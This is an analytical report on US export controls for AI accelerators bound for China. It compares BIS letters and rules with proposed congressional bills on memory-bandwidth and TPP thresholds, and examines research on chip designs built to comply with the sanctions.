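BIS restricted the H20 by letter. Its regulations allow it to tell an individual company that certain products need a licence, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that April that the government had told it on the 9th that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese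 supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, made a similar disclosure about its MI308.

Nvidia's filing gave no numbers. They emerged when the Financial Times reported on a message from Intel to its Chinese customers. According to that report, Intel needed a licence for any chip that reached one of these levels:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth
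- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two added together

This is weaker evidence than a published regulation because it is a newspaper's account of how one company described its own letter. It fits Nvidia's description, which also mentions memory, interconnect and a combination of the two, but the reported limits are lower than that description suggests. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, about three times the reported DRAM limit.

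The H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second and its connection to the server adds about 128, for a total of about 1,028, just under the interconnect limit. The combined limit prevents a designer from going close to both of the other limits at once. A chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth and 500 of interconnect bandwidth meets the two separate limits but exceeds the combined one, at 1,800. The reported limits do not include TPP, so halving the H20's arithmetic speed again would not have removed the need for a licence.

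The requirement took effect at once, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to approve H20 sales. In August the government began issuing licences and asked for 15 per cent of the revenue, but it kept the licence requirement in place.

The limits seem to have stayed in force for other products. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was preparing a new chip for China, the RTX6000D, with ordinary graphics memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit of 1,400. A bandwidth that close would be an odd coincidence if the limit no longer applied. The report also supports the 1,400 figure, because the message that revealed the figure came from a different company.

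It is harder to tell whether the letters still apply, because the January 2026 rule does not mention them and letters to individual companies can change without public notice. This matters most for chips like the H20, which have a TPP just under 2,400 and fall outside 3A090. Without the letters, the H20's memory bandwidth would not trigger a licence requirement.

### January 2026: a bandwidth ceiling for case-by-case review

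The January 2026 rule put a DRAM bandwidth limit for finished AI chips into published regulations. As the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it, an application to export a chip to China or Macau can receive case-by-case review if

TPP < 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second

A chip must meet both the arithmetic condition and the memory bandwidth condition. Some commentary joins them with "or", which would make the policy far looser. The three designs from Davies and colleagues that were identical under 3A090 show the difference. Each has a TPP of 18,000, below the arithmetic ceiling. The HBM3e design has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second and meets both conditions. The HBM4 design, at 18,000 gigabytes per second, and the design with 3D-stacked DRAM, at 30,000, exceed the bandwidth limit, so BIS would presume denial. If the rule said "or", all three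 would qualify because their TPP is below the ceiling.

BIS named two chips that meet the conditions, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below both ceilings, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to them. AMD's specifications list about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the ceilings to fit these two products. It did not explain in the rule why 6,500 gigabytes per second in particular would mark a security risk.

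The January ceiling affects only how BIS reviews a licence application. Whether a seller needs a licence still depends on 3A090, and therefore on TPP and performance density, so the ceiling applies to chips that already have a lot of computing power. An H20 with its memory bandwidth raised from 4,000 to 10,000 gigabytes per second would be far over the ceiling, but 3A090 would not cover it because its TPP would still be 2,368. Only a letter like those of April 2025 would stop the sale.

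The policy applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule and that are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere. The applicant must show that the export will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and the buyer must screen its own users and protect the site. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that higher US tariffs on semiconductors, also tied to performance thresholds, came at the same time. Members of Congress have since used some of the rule's numbers in bills, and critics have called the policy too generous.

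#### Definitions

Total DRAM bandwidth includes both HBM and GDDR, while interconnect bandwidth covers the chip's external links, including its connection to the rest of the server.

Traffic to distant DRAM over an external link could count as either interconnect or DRAM bandwidth. Under BIS's notes, an exporter that counts it as interconnect bandwidth leaves it out of the DRAM figure. Otherwise, the exporter must count it as DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it.

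Suppose a chip reads its own HBM at 6,000 gigabytes per second and can read another 800 from distant memory over an external link. Under the January rule, the chip passes if the 800 counts as interconnect bandwidth, because its total DRAM bandwidth is then 6,000. If the 800 counts as DRAM bandwidth instead, the total is 6,800 and the chip fails. The exporter must count the 800 in at least one of the two figures, but the rule doesn't cap interconnect bandwidth, so the classification can decide whether the chip passes. The April letters reportedly capped both interconnect bandwidth and the combined total, so the classification would have made less difference under them.

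#### Capacity and laboratory tests

Exporters must report five specifications for each chip: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, "copackaged DRAM capacity" and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. They must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch.

An exporter has to state a chip's memory capacity and a laboratory has to confirm it, but there is no limit on capacity and the notes do not define it. The wording suggests gigabytes of DRAM inside the package, which would exclude graphics memory on the circuit board. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the MI325X has 256, but this difference does not affect whether either chip gets case-by-case review. Officials can still consider capacity when they decide whether to approve a particular application.

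A laboratory must test every shipment, but it may check a sample it chooses instead of each chip. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It certifies that TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity are no higher than the application states, and the exporter must send BIS the certificate before the chips leave the country. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

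The laboratory check makes the memory capacity reported in an application close to a fixed limit for that licence. If an exporter with approval for the 141-gigabyte H200 tried to ship a version with twice the memory, the laboratory would find more than the application described. The exporter could still apply openly to ship the larger version, which the January ceilings would not rule out.

#### The volume cap

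The January policy also limits quantity. Under the rule's operative text, the aggregate TPP exported to China or Macau can be no more than half the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States, for the same products, from their launch until the application. BIS's introduction to the rule and a summary by the law firm Pillsbury instead describe a cap on shipments of 50 per cent of the amount of a product sold to customers in the United States.

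The two versions give the same limit if all the chips are identical. For 100,000 H200s sold in the United States, the cap is about 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H200s. The two versions differ if the exported chips are slower. Suppose Nvidia halved the arithmetic speed of its exports without changing their memory, and BIS still accepted them as the same product. The TPP cap would then allow 100,000 chips. Their total arithmetic speed would match that of 50,000 H200s, but their total memory bandwidth would be 480,000 terabytes per second instead of 240,000. BIS could refuse to treat the slower chip as the same product, and the applicant would have to explain the change. Even so, a policy that limits each chip's bandwidth does not limit the total bandwidth exported.

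### November 2026: remote access without a memory term

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position by requiring a licence from anyone who exports controlled chips, or transfers them within a country, knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

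Morrison Foerster notes that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. The rule also applies to a data centre that starts below the limit and later exceeds it. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

Because the limit is a total, it is possible to work out how many chips of each type fit under it, and how much memory they bring with them:

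| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | 5,067 | 757 | 757 |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 20,300 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Total memory capacity (terabytes) | 486 | 61 | 107 |

With the same total TPP, the H20 fleet has eight times the memory bandwidth and eight times the memory capacity of the H100 fleet. How much more work it could do depends on the text length. With 10,000-token conversations, eight-chip servers of H20s and H100s had about the same ceiling in the earlier comparison, so the H20 fleet could produce up to 6.7 times as many tokens per second because it has 6.7 times as many chips. With 1,000-token conversations, arithmetic limits both fleets, and they have nearly the same ceiling, at somewhat over 10 million tokens per second. The H20 fleet would cost more to buy and run.

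The rule may not limit H20s at all, because it covers only chips in 3A090 and a few related entries, and the H20 is just outside 3A090. The calculation is still a fair test of TPP as a measure of a data centre, and the H200 column shows a smaller version of the same problem among chips that the rule does cover. An operator can replace 757 H100s with 757 H200s and gain 43 per cent more memory bandwidth and 76 per cent more capacity without increasing the data centre's total TPP.

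Morrison Foerster notes that the new control also excludes HBM sold on its own. That is understandable, since a data centre has little use for loose memory stacks. It is more surprising that the control sets no bandwidth limit for the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to align the protections for remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments, and the policy for shipments to China has had a bandwidth ceiling since January.

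That ceiling appears to be unchanged. The November rule amends parts 742 and 748 of the export regulations, which contain the January conditions, but neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, in its summary of the amendments, nor Morrison Foerster lists a change to the 21,000 or 6,500 limits. A seller who wants to ship a chip with more than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth to China therefore still faces a presumption of denial. If a Chinese company rents the same chip in another country, the November limit is based only on the chip's TPP.

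## What thresholds have been proposed, and which chips would each catch?

Under the published rules, a chip with a low enough TPP can be exported to China without a licence, however fast its memory is, unless BIS has sent its maker a letter requiring one. A think tank and several members of Congress have proposed closing this gap by adding memory to the definition of a controlled chip. The highest bandwidth limit proposed is nearly three times the lowest. One version is close to becoming law.

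### The Institute for Progress options

IFP set out two options in April 2025, shortly before Nvidia disclosed the H20 letter. The first would extend the December 2024 HBM control to finished products by restricting any AI chip "designed or marketed for use in a data center" whose package includes HBM that already needs a licence on its own. The second would "use memory bandwidth as an export-control parameter" alongside TPP and performance density. IFP pointed out that the HBM option would let BIS reuse an existing threshold, while a bandwidth limit would be easier to adjust. It gave no number for the bandwidth limit, but the bills in Congress later included several.

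The HBM option covers the H20, but it depends on the type of memory, not the chip's total bandwidth. A chip would be controlled if even one of its stacks exceeded the bandwidth density limit of 2. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, has four HBM2 stacks with a combined bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second and a density of about 2.4. Its TPP of 2,000 and performance density of about 2.5 leave it outside 3A090, but the HBM option would cover it. The option would not require a licence for a new data-centre card with graphics memory running at 1,398 gigabytes per second. BIS could exempt the V100 by copying its existing licence exception for stacks with a density of up to 3.3, but the card with graphics memory would still need no licence despite having more bandwidth.

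### The bills with a limit of 1,400

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 3150, uses the three limits that Intel reportedly received in April 2025. Its definition of an "advanced integrated circuit" includes everything in 3A090 and related entries, plus any chip that reaches certain levels of TPP and performance density. It also includes a chip with any one of these:

- "a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more"
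- an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 or more

A seller would need a licence to ship such a chip to a Chinese company, and would have to certify that American customers had first refusal. This would require the seller to offer the chips publicly for at least 15 business days, have no backlog of American orders and give foreign buyers no better terms than American ones. BIS would have to reject any application without this certification. A chip that exceeds the bill's memory limit could therefore still go to China if no American customer wanted it.

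The act began as an amendment to the 2025 defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) also declared a policy of denying licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above. According to Tom's Hardware, an early version already had the 1,400 limit, but a TPP of 2,400 was enough by itself to cover a chip, whereas S. 3150 also requires a certain performance density. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* described the measure as a response to President Trump's decision to allow H20 sales, and noted that thresholds such as memory bandwidth would cover that chip.

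In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), H.R. 6875, which has the same three memory limits but heavier consequences. BIS would have to send each licence application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that components "such as high-bandwidth memory" were plentiful enough to meet all American demand. The bill would also cancel existing licences and stop new ones until the government had delivered a national security strategy on chips.

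Senator Jim Banks, who also sponsored the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), numbered S. 4456, keeps the three memory limits for "covered" chips and adds an upper tier of "restricted" ones. A covered chip is also restricted if it meets any of these conditions:

- its TPP is 21,000 or more
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more
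- it went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reaches the bill's ordinary limits on TPP and performance density

In June 2026 Mast filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would put the same definitions into the House's defence bill. It would require BIS to refuse every licence for a restricted chip.

The upper tier has no memory limit, which greatly reduces the effect of the memory limits. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 2,300, a performance density of 3 and a memory bandwidth of 20,000 gigabytes per second, five times the H20's, would be covered but not restricted, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress. A chip launched the same day with a TPP of 4,800 and slow memory would be restricted. The H200 stays out of the upper tier because it went on sale before 2026 and its performance density is about 19.4. The three designs from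 Davies and colleagues would all be restricted because each has a density of 22.5. Their very different memory speeds would again make no difference.

### The SAFE Chips Act

The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (S. 3374), which U.S. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced on 4 December 2025, has much higher memory limits and a much harsher penalty. It would cover chips with at least 4,100 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 5,000 GB/s of the two combined. The Secretary of Commerce would have to "deny any application" to send such a chip to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and could not change the limits for 30 months.

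The higher numbers reflect what the sponsors wanted. Senator Pete Ricketts' office said in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025) that the bill would write the administration's existing limits into law and cover only chips "more powerful than those currently licensed for export". BIS was then licensing the H20. A month later it opened case-by-case review to the H200, which the bill would have banned.

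Some members of Congress have proposed a ban with no memory threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) relies on the control list's codes as they stood in January 2025, so it would not cover the H20 unless officials found it "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed chip. The other bills also use that phrase, and none of them defines it.

### Status in December 2026

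None of these measures is law. The GAIN AI Act came closest in 2025, when the Senate included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (MacKenzie, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final bill left it out. It was introduced as a separate bill in November 2025, but the bill tracker congress.wiki showed no progress since then in mid-2026. The SAFE Chips Act had not advanced either. Its latest action was referral to committee, according to wtfvote.us' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*.

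The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further in Congress. In July 2026 Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill for 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three export-control measures aimed at China in the defence legislation (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had come out in support.

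His approval was the last that the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal expected congressional leaders to release the combined bill within days. He described a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and a 30-day window for Congress to block other sales, but did not mention memory. S. 4456 would instead have fixed its definitions for 24 months after the strategy, so the negotiators have probably changed at least some of the text, and it is unclear whether the 1,400 limit survived.

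### Extra triggers and extra ceilings

In all the bills with memory limits, memory works as an extra trigger. A chip comes under control if

TPP and density reach a listed level, **or** DRAM bandwidth does, **or** interconnect bandwidth does, **or** the sum does

The January 2026 rule requires a chip to be below both the arithmetic limit and the memory limit to qualify for case-by-case review.

Adding a limit makes either kind of rule stricter. A chip escapes a list of triggers only if it is below every one, so cutting only its arithmetic speed doesn't help if its memory is still too fast. A rule that caught only chips exceeding every limit would be much weaker, because falling below one limit would be enough to escape. The 2022 rule worked this way, and Nvidia's A800 escaped it with slower links alone.

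A trigger can impose a licence requirement on a chip that previously needed no licence, such as the H20 before April 2025, while a ceiling only sorts chips that already need one. The H200's memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is far above the 1,400 trigger and well below the 6,500 ceiling. A law could use both thresholds, with a low trigger to select the sales that officials examine and a high ceiling to select those they normally refuse.

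### Nine chips against the limits

The table applies the proposals to nine chips. "TPP test" means the TPP and performance density levels that the GAIN AI, AI OVERWATCH and SAFE Chips bills share. The next two columns show which memory or interconnect limits each chip reaches, and the last shows whether it has the type of memory that IFP's HBM option would cover. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second. The table does not yet apply the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres.

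| Chip | TPP | DRAM | Inter-connect | Sum | TPP test | 1,400 / 1,100 / 1,700 | 4,100 / 1,100 / 5,000 | HBM option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | No | DRAM, sum | Sum | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 1,028 | 5,828 | Yes | DRAM, sum | DRAM, sum | Yes |
| AMD MI308 | Not published | About 5,300 | About 1,024 | About 6,324 | No | DRAM, sum | DRAM, sum | Yes |
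| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1,024 | 7,024 | Yes | DRAM, sum | DRAM, sum | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 (80 gigabytes) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 664 | 2,703 | Yes | DRAM, sum | None | Yes |
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 864 | 64 | 928 | No | None | None | No |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Not published | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 | No | None | None | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 | Yes | DRAM, sum | None | No |
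| Groq LPU (first generation) | 6,000 | 0 | About 540 | About 540 | Yes | None | None | No |

The interconnect column gives the total for a chip's links to other accelerators and its PCIe connection, the standard link to the rest of the server. Nvidia and AMD don't publish full datasheets for the chips they make only for China, so the figures for the H20, L20, RTX Pro 6000D and MI308 are less certain than the rest. Reuters called the RTX Pro 6000D the RTX6000D. Its "No" for the TPP test assumes that Nvidia kept the card outside 3A090.

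The memory limits change the outcome for only two of the nine chips, the H20 and the MI308. The TPP test already covers five of the others, and the L20 and the RTX Pro 6000D are below every limit. This is to be expected, because makers had little reason to sell chips with very fast memory and little computing power before the TPP limits existed. But the H20 and the MI308 are commercially important, and the next chip of this kind could have much faster memory.

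The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a die of 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 3.14, just under the control threshold of 3.2. Its memory bandwidth of 864 gigabytes per second is well below even the strictest limit. The Groq chip, made by an American company for fast inference, keeps its working data in 230 megabytes of on-chip SRAM. It reads this memory at up to 80,000 gigabytes per second, twenty times the H20's memory bandwidth. Its DRAM bandwidth is zero, however, so the bills cover it only because of its arithmetic performance.

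#### The H20 and the 5,000 limit

Tom's Hardware reported that the SAFE Chips Act would restrict Nvidia and AMD to selling chips of the H20 and MI308 class. The bill would allow the H20 only if its PCIe connection doesn't count toward the limit on combined bandwidth. The chip has 4,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth and 900 GB/s over its NVLink connections to other GPUs, for a total of 4,900 GB/s, which is under the limit. If PCIe counts, it adds about 128 GB/s, and the new total of about 5,028 GB/s would put the H20 over the limit and ban it.

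The bill doesn't define interconnect bandwidth, but BIS has usually counted every connection. An older control list entry quoted by IFP refers to the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", and the January 2026 definition is similar. The sponsors' numbers look as if someone added 100 to the H20's 4,000 and 4,900 without counting PCIe. That would explain why the bill seems to ban a chip its sponsors didn't mean to ban.

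On these figures, however, the H20 exceeds the limit by only 28 gigabytes per second, and its memory bandwidth is rounded. A rating of 4.0 terabytes per second could mean anything from 3,950 to 4,050 gigabytes per second, which puts the sum between 4,978 and 5,078. The H20 is probably over the limit, but an exact specification could show that it is under. Nvidia could also get it under the limit by slowing the memory by less than 1 per cent.

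The 5,000 limit on the sum affects only chips that are close to both of the other limits, because a chip just below both has a sum of almost 5,200. It removes less than half a per cent of the combinations that the other two allow, and the H20 is, by coincidence, among them. With the 1,400 and 1,100 limits, the 1,700 limit on the sum removes about a fifth of the combinations. To meet all three of these limits without changing the H20's links, Nvidia would have to cut the chip's memory bandwidth by 83 per cent, to below 672 gigabytes per second.

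#### The MI308 and the 4,100 limit

The claim about the MI308 looks wrong by a wider margin. Third-party listings describe the chip as an MI300X, AMD's 2023 accelerator, with most of its arithmetic units switched off and its memory left intact. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second. If the MI308 has the same bandwidth, it exceeds the 4,100 limit by 29 per cent, and the 5,000 limit even before its links are counted. The reports would be right only if AMD had cut the memory bandwidth by nearly a quarter. The sponsors' description of the bill has the same problem, since the MI308 was one of the chips the administration had agreed to license.

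#### What the two bandwidth limits allow

For a 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit form, a chip just under the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second can generate at most 20 tokens per second for one user. A chip just under the 4,100 limit can generate at most 58, slightly more than the H20's 57. The lower limit therefore allows about a third of the H20's decode speed, and the higher one allows all of it. A buyer can exceed these per-chip ceilings by spreading the model over several chips, though the interconnect limits make that less efficient.

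### Chips that are not for data centres

Every bill with memory limits excludes chips "not designed or marketed for data centers", or uses nearly the same words. Without this exclusion, a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second would cover the RTX 5090, a gaming card with a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second.

The bills' exclusion has no TPP limit, whereas 3A090 excludes such chips only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704, would therefore be covered by 3A090 but not by the bills, and its exporters would need to follow only the current rules. Under the SAFE Chips Act, for example, BIS would have to refuse a licence for an A100 but could grant one for an RTX 5090, which has a higher TPP and nearly as much bandwidth.

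The test depends on how the maker intends the chip to be used, but a buyer may use it differently. A company could physically fill a server with gaming cards. The server would have less memory per card and no NVLink, so it would be awkward for running large models but would suit small ones. A card with graphics memory, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, still counts as a data-centre product if its maker sells it for servers.

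S. 4456 and the Mast amendment also exclude central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server. This looks like a correction to the earlier bills. AMD's EPYC 9005 server processors, launched in 2024, read their DRAM at 614 gigabytes per second, and their 128 PCIe lanes carry about 1,024. The total is 1,638, just under the combined limit of 1,700. AMD has announced up to 1,600 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the next generation, enough to exceed the 1,400 limit on memory bandwidth. The GAIN AI Act and H.R. 6875 do not exclude CPUs, so they would treat an ordinary server processor as an advanced AI chip.

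### A limit on capacity

None of the proposals caps memory capacity. The closest provision, in the AI OVERWATCH bills, requires considering the supply of HBM, but it concerns American buyers' access to memory rather than how much memory a chip holds.

A cap on memory capacity would catch few conventional chips that a bandwidth limit would miss, because the chips with the most HBM generally also have the highest memory bandwidth. The MI325X has 256 gigabytes of memory, the MI308 reportedly 192, the H200 141, the H20 96, the A100 80, the L20 48 and the RTX 5090 32. A cap of 90 gigabytes would catch the H20, H200, MI308 and MI325X, the same four that reach a memory limit in the SAFE Chips Act.

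A capacity limit would mainly affect chips with a lot of slow memory. Qualcomm has announced an inference card, the AI200, with 768 gigabytes of the low-power DRAM common in phones. A card like that can hold a very large model and many users' KV caches, even if it answers each user slowly. Bandwidth limits may miss it, and TPP limits may too if its computing performance is modest.

Whether a cap covered such products would depend on how it defined memory capacity. A cap on "copackaged DRAM capacity", which exporters already report to BIS, would probably miss them, because makers usually put low-power and graphics DRAM on the circuit board rather than in the chip's package. That cap would mostly catch the same chips as the bandwidth limits. If BIS counted all attached memory instead, it would have to exempt CPUs, since a single server processor can use several terabytes. It would also have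 to decide whether the cap applied per chip or per card. Skymizer's HTX-301 has 64 gigabytes per chip but several chips on each card, so a 90-gigabyte cap would catch it only if it applied per card.

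## Would a measure that combines memory and arithmetic work better?

The bills in Congress and the January 2026 rule set a separate threshold for each specification. A regulator could instead look for the combination of specifications that best predicts how fast a chip runs AI models, and base the control on that. Two Princeton computer architects, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), argue for this approach in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*.

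### The Ning and Wentzlaff study

Ning and Wentzlaff searched for chip designs that comply with the US limits on TPP, performance density and "device bandwidth", which probably means the link speed that the 2022 rule capped. Their best compliant designs were 4 per cent better at prefill and 27 per cent better at decode than "a restricted device baseline". Their abstract doesn't identify that device, the simulator or the language models they tested, but "restricted" most naturally means that the controls cover the device. If so, a designer could obey the rules and still beat a chip that needs a licence. The larger gain at decode makes sense for rules that cap arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, because a compliant designer has little room to speed up prefill but can speed up decode with faster memory.

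They also compared ways of predicting a chip's performance. Combining the usual performance figures with limits on the chip's architecture gave performance distributions up to 42.4 times narrower than using theoretical arithmetic speed alone.

Among hypothetical chips with a TPP of 2,300 and memory bandwidths from 800 to 3,200 gigabytes per second, the decode ceiling for one user of a 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit form ranges from 11 to 46 tokens per second. A regulator who knows only the TPP can't tell a slow chip from one four times as fast. If the regulator also knows that the bandwidth is between 1,300 and 1,400 gigabytes per second, the ceiling ranges from 18.6 to 20 tokens per second, which is 24 times narrower, and the regulator can predict decode speed to within a few per cent.

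As the example shows, much of the narrowing behind the 42.4 figure is built in, because bandwidth largely determines decode speed and a measure that includes bandwidth is bound to predict it better. The figure is also a best case ("up to"), and other combinations or workloads presumably gave less. A narrow distribution isn't necessarily a low one, since chips with bandwidths between 3,900 and 4,000 would be just as predictable and much faster. A real limit would set only a maximum, so slower chips would pass too, but this matters less in practice because makers tend to build right up to the maximum, as Nvidia did with the H20's TPP.

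### How much each specification contributes

Ning and Wentzlaff had already worked on a simulator that tests such designs one change at a time. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCompass*, checked it against real Nvidia, AMD and Google hardware. Its average error was 0.7 per cent for prefill and 7.5 per cent for decode. They then varied a simulated A100. For the arithmetic comparison they started from a version with all 128 of its cores switched on, and for the others from the 108-core version that Nvidia sells. The test was one layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, spread over four chips, with eight users and prompts of 2,048 tokens:

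| Change to the chip | Effect on prefill | Effect on decode |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic cut to a quarter | 3.25 times as long | 0.1 per cent slower |
| Bandwidth raised from 800 to 2,000 gigabytes per second | 14.3 per cent less time | 1.88 times as fast |
| Bandwidth raised from 2,000 to 3,200 | 3.5 per cent gain | 26 per cent gain |
| On-chip memory per core raised from 64 to 192 kilobytes | 18 per cent gain | At most 0.5 per cent gain |

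At this batch size, prefill depends almost entirely on arithmetic and decode on bandwidth. The full 128-core chip has a TPP of about 5,900 under the BIS formula, and the version with a quarter of the arithmetic has about 1,480. Both figures count only the units that multiply matrices, as datasheets normally do. The smaller figure is below every threshold in 3A090, so a maker could ship that chip to China without a licence, unless BIS had sent the maker a letter requiring one. The buyer would lose almost no decode performance.

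Zhang and colleagues also proposed a chip with half the arithmetic and the same memory. It kept 95 per cent of the full chip's performance on 58 per cent of the die area, and they estimated that the die would cost $80 instead of $151. Its TPP is about 2,960 on 478 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 6.2. This is just over the 5.92 threshold, so the chip stays in the stricter tier of 3A090. Its maker could move it to the milder tier by adding about 22 square millimetres of unused silicon.

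Architects normally try to make a die small, because a small die is cheaper and less likely to have a defect, but a limit on performance density rewards a large one. This is probably part of what Ning meant by saying that existing policies make chips more expensive to manufacture, in *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), a talk at the Swiss university EPFL. Ning's thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), argues more generally that current rules seem counterintuitive given how architects usually design chips.

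Another of Zhang and colleagues' designs shows a weakness in any measure built only from TPP and bandwidth. They doubled the A100's arithmetic and replaced its 80 gigabytes of HBM with 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which halved the bandwidth to 1 terabyte per second. With as many users as the memory could hold, the new chip produced 1.42 times as many tokens per second as the A100, at an estimated cost of $296 instead of $711. The extra capacity allowed much larger batches, so halving the bandwidth did not reduce total output. The current rules would cover this chip, since its TPP is about 11,800, but a score that was lower for chips with slow memory would underrate it for bulk work.

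### Gaming chips and AI chips

Current law separates gaming cards from data-centre chips partly by how the maker designs and markets them. BIS needed a test of this kind once it stopped using link speed. Before that change, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that a limit on computing power alone would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". The drawback, according to CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, was that the rules might also cover the graphics chips in a video-games market worth $40 billion a year.

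Ning and Wentzlaff would replace the marketing test with an architectural one. They argue that limits on a chip's internal features could steer makers towards gaming chips with "inherently limited" AI performance. A laboratory could check these features, and a maker couldn't change them by marketing the chip differently.

The abstract doesn't list the features, but the earlier simulations suggest candidates. Most graphics work runs on a GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, while AI work depends on its matrix units. A cap on the matrix units would slow prefill severely, and a cap on the memory beside each core would slow it somewhat. Neither would slow decode much. To do that, the regulator would need to limit memory bandwidth or capacity, but games also benefit from fast memory.

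The matrix units are also useful to gamers, because Nvidia's cards use them to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Nvidia uses the same die design in its RTX 5090 gaming card and in workstation cards that it sells for AI. An architectural rule could force it to design separate dies, which would cost far more than marketing the same die differently. The approach looks sound for prefill and training, but a clean division between gaming and AI is much harder to find for decode.

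### A simple time model

A combined measure can be as simple as an estimate of how long a chip takes to do a particular job:

time = (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) + (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Unlike the roofline, this adds the two times together, as if the chip never calculated and read memory at once.

If the same 70-billion-weight model, in 8-bit form, answers a 10,000-token prompt with 1,000 tokens, the chip must perform two operations per weight for each of the 11,000 tokens, or 1,540 trillion in total. It reads the 70 gigabytes of weights once for the prompt and about once for each token of the answer, or roughly 70,000 gigabytes in all.

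The H100 takes 0.8 seconds for the arithmetic and 20.9 seconds for the reading, a total of 21.7 seconds. The H20 takes 5.2 seconds for the arithmetic and 17.5 seconds for the reading, a total of 22.7 seconds. By this measure the two chips are nearly equal, although the H100 has 6.7 times the TPP.

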